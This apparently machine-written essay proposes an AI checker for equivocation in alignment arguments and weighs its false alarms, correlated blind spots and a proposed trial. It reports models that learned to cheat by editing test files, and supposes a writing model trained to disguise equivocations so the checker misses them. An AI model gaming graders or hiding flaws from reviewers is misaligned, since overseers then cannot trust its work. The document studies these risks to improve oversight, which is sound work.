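2. Gloss each use of the key terms. For every term that connects one premise to another or to the conclusion, the checker paraphrases each use separately and gives an example of what the word would apply to.
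3. Substitute one sense throughout. The checker writes out one version of the argument for each sense.
4. Test the inference. For each version, the checker decides whether the conclusion follows and whether each premise is true, false or in need of evidence. It then does the same for the mixed reading.
5. Report the result. The checker names the word, its senses and their locations, and states what the argument would need in order to work with each sense.

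The examples in the second step matter because people often define a word one way and use it another. One reader of Turner's post suggested asking for a typical example whenever someone uses a word like "optimiser". A separate copy of the model could paraphrase each passage, so that the first paraphrase doesn't influence the rest. Cross-examination is similar in that saved copies of a debater answer the questions.

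For the argument about reward, a useful report might be:

> In premise 1, "optimise" means "was selected for scoring well", which the text supports by describing training. Premise 2 is plausible only if the word means "represents and pursues". If the word has the first meaning throughout, premise 2 is false. If it has the second, premise 1 needs evidence that this system pursues reward. Premise 3 needs evidence that the goal lasts. The conclusion may still be true.

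A reader can check every sentence of the checker's report against the text. If the checker only warned about the word "optimise", the reader would have to work out where its sense changed and whether that mattered. The checker also needs to be able to report that a word changes sense without harming the argument, or that it is unclear from the text which sense the author meant.

Each of the first four steps can go wrong. As in the earlier tests, a model may reconstruct a famous argument from memory, overlook a sense of a word or draw too fine a distinction. In the fourth step, researchers may disagree about whether a premise is true. The checker should then report that the premise needs evidence and leave the verdict to them.

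### How many reports would be right?

Suppose a long document contains 200 inferences, of which 10 equivocate, and a checker catches 70% of these. The table compares two false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Equivocations caught | Equivocations missed | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 3 | 19 | 27% |
| 2% | 7 | 3 | About 4 | About 64% |

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how common equivocation is in alignment research. But a 10% false-alarm rate is not pessimistic compared with the earlier experiments, where the Llama models that Singh tested exceeded it in five of six comparisons. It is encouraging that the newest models rarely rejected solvable engineering problems, although some solved fewer valid problems when told to look for flaws.

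Whether the checker reduces errors overall depends on what authors do with the false reports. Suppose they accept every report, repair all seven real equivocations, and damage a sound inference in response to a share *s* of the false reports. The change in the number of errors is then

change = 19*s* − 7

With 19 false reports, the checker adds more errors than it repairs if *s*, the share of false reports that lead to a new error, is above 7/19, or about 37%. With only four, it repairs more than it adds even if every false report leads to a new error. Catching 90% of equivocations instead of 70% would repair only two more. If authors tend to trust the checker, a developer should therefore work on reducing false reports first.

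A checker adds an error when it wrongly flags a sound argument as equivocation and someone dismisses the argument as a result, whether the argument is for AI risk or for safety.

Authors who examine the reports will reject many of the false ones, which then mainly waste time. If each report takes ten minutes to examine, the 26 reports at the higher false-alarm rate take over four hours, or about 37 minutes for each real equivocation. At the lower rate, each real equivocation takes about 16 minutes. Either could be worth the time for an argument that a powerful system is safe to deploy. But people who have just read several false reports may give the next one less attention.

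### Why a checker could help

Much of the work in finding an equivocation is keeping track of what each term means, which people do badly. In the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, one reader describes keeping in mind both a charitable guess at what the speaker means by a loaded term and what the reader would mean by it. If the argument fails on either interpretation, the reader asks about it. This takes so much working memory that the reader basically can't do it when tired. Asking for an example is easier in conversation, but someone reading a document has to leave a comment and wait for an answer.

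A model can list the possible senses of a term, write a paraphrase beside each of 50 uses of "goal", and do it again after every revision, all of which costs much less than paying an expert. It can be useful without being very reliable, because once it has pointed out two senses of a word, a person can often quickly confirm the equivocation, even one they would never have noticed themselves.

The safest kind of checker would show the author every use of a key term next to a paraphrase of that use, and let the author judge whether the differences in meaning affect the argument. A wrong paraphrase could still mislead the author, but the checker would not label a sound argument fallacious, because it would give no verdict. New researchers might benefit most, since Turner thinks they are especially likely to be misled by loaded terms.

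A dedicated checker also has an advantage over an ordinary chatbot because its only task is to look for fallacies. Models often miss them when they are doing something else.

### How a checker could spread confusion

A checker may adopt the author's sense of a word. In the conversation about the World Cup, a Llama model recognised that the user was redefining "host" but still answered in the new sense. The author of the argument about reward might similarly tell the checker that "optimise" means "pursue" in this field. A compliant checker would withdraw its report, when it should reply that premise 1 then needs different evidence. Developers could reduce this problem by giving each revision to a new copy of the model that hasn't seen the author's objections.

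The model that writes an argument and the model that checks it may also have the same blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that shared weights, training data and training methods make the errors of AIs doing research more correlated than those of human researchers. If Turner is right, many of the alignment texts that models are trained on slide from "selected for" to "pursues". A model trained on them could make the same slide when it writes an argument and miss it when it checks one.

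A second checker would help much less than it seems to if it missed the same equivocations as the first. If two checkers each miss 30% of equivocations, both will miss only 9% when their misses are independent, but 30% when they miss the same ones. In the second case, their agreement will create false confidence. Using models from different companies might help somewhat, but these models learn from much of the same text.

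Fluent writing can also seem more reliable than it is. One model gave high ratings to many worthless critiques before it was trained as a judge, and a checker with the same weakness might miss a polished equivocation. The checker's own reports will be fluent too, so authors may present a report of no equivocation as proof that an argument is sound.

In the example with a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean report lowers the chance that a particular inference equivocates from 5% to about 1.7%:

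(0.05 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.017

That is a real improvement for one inference. But if a conclusion depends on 30 such inferences with independent errors, the chance that at least one contains an equivocation only falls from about 79% to about 41%.

The most serious risk comes from training a writing model to satisfy the checker. Suppose a model's drafts contain ten equivocations, and the checker reports seven. Training might teach the model to repair four of these and disguise the other three. The checker would then report none, although six remained. For example, the model could disguise an equivocation on "optimise" by using a vaguer phrase such as "is oriented towards", which has no clear second sense to report. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that optimising research for approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

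Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence that such training could also have wider effects. They tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On a set of short programming problems, the documents about the grader's preferences shifted the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the models' cheating methods, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. A writing model that learned to exploit an equivocation checker might likewise become more responsive to whoever grades its research.

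Developers can avoid some of this by keeping the checker out of training and using it only to inspect finished work. Even then, authors who revise a text until the warnings stop put similar but much weaker pressure on it.

### Automating conceptual alignment research

The value of a checker depends partly on how much alignment research consists of conceptual arguments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In the easiest kind to evaluate, people check whether a number went up, such as a test score after a new training method. In normal science, they can test predictions with experiments or check a proof. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether the argument is right, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record much weaker there.

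Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. His plan is to automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. Automated researchers could, for example, run many experiments on whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult work, and on how models behave when nobody can check their answers. An equivocation checker suits this plan well because researchers can measure how often it finds an equivocation that experts agree is there, whereas they can't run an experiment to find out whether a philosophical argument is right.

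The argument about reward also shows that conceptual work can lead to experiments. Once researchers separated "selected for scoring well" from "pursues reward", they could design an experiment to test whether a model pursues reward. Some disputes in alignment might become testable like this, though most in philosophy won't.

Critics of the essay object that conceptual work can't be neatly postponed, because experiments depend on it. The o3 study, for instance, first needed a definition of reward-seeking and an argument that its method measured it. Critics also point out that when a model names something missing from an argument, a person can usually tell whether it is right, but a person can't easily confirm a model's claim that nothing is missing. Likewise, people can examine a checker's reports of equivocation but won't see the cases it missed. Carlsmith answers the general worry by arguing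 that other sciences also need ways to get good work out of AI, so there will be strong commercial pressure to solve such problems. He also acknowledges that mistakes in alignment may do more harm and that solutions from other fields may come too late.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI systems helps to assess whether the next one is scheming. They worry that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when later work fails, but AI developers might discover one only after deploying a dangerous system.

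A particular concern is combining evidence whose errors are correlated, a problem that equivocation could cause. Suppose ten studies find that a model is "honest", and all ten mean that it rarely states falsehoods on a test. A safety assessment then uses "honest" to mean that the model would not deceive its developers about anything important. The ten studies look like independent support, but the same change of meaning weakens them all. A checker should read the assessment together with the studies behind it, because it would not find the equivocation by reading each study separately.

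Despite this contrast, Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues both think that evaluating conceptual work is a central difficulty and that AI-assisted oversight is a leading approach whose success is uncertain. A checker for equivocation could remove one source of error from that evaluation, but it would not show whether the premises are true, the evidence is representative or the argument omits an important consideration.

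### A trial that would settle the question

A good trial would measure how the checker changes people's work, because a tool can score well on a benchmark and still lead authors to damage sound arguments. Researchers could give alignment researchers draft arguments to revise and randomly assign them to one of four conditions:

- no help beyond an instruction to look for equivocation
- a written version of the five steps, to follow by hand
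- a checker that only lists the uses of each key term with paraphrases
- a checker that also gives verdicts

If people do just as well with the written steps as with the model, the benefit comes from the method, not the model.

The main outcome would be the number of equivocations left in the revised texts plus the number of sound inferences that the authors damaged or wrongly removed. Experts who don't know which help each author received would count both. They should count an inference as equivocal only if they agree on the word, its two senses and which premise needs each sense. They should record disagreements as a separate category, since forcing a verdict would hide the kind of ambiguity the trial is about.

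The drafts should include pairs of texts that differ only in whether a key word keeps its sense, to show whether the checker responds to the equivocation itself. They should also include texts in which a word changes its sense harmlessly, to test for false alarms. Real arguments are needed too, because planted equivocations may be easier to find than those that careful authors overlook. All the texts should be new, so that the checker can't recall published criticism of them.

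Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 80 equivocations. If only 5% of real inferences contain one, experts would need to examine about 1,600 inferences to find that many, so researchers would have to plant many of the 80. To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, they would need about 750 sound inferences.

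Two additions would test the risks that a single round of revision can't reveal. Researchers could compare a checker from the same model family as the writer with one from a different family, to see whether the same-family checker misses more of the writer's equivocations. They could also train a writing model against the checker for several rounds while experts read a random sample of its output. If the checker flagged fewer equivocations over time but the experts found just as many, the model would have learned to write equivocations that the checker misses.
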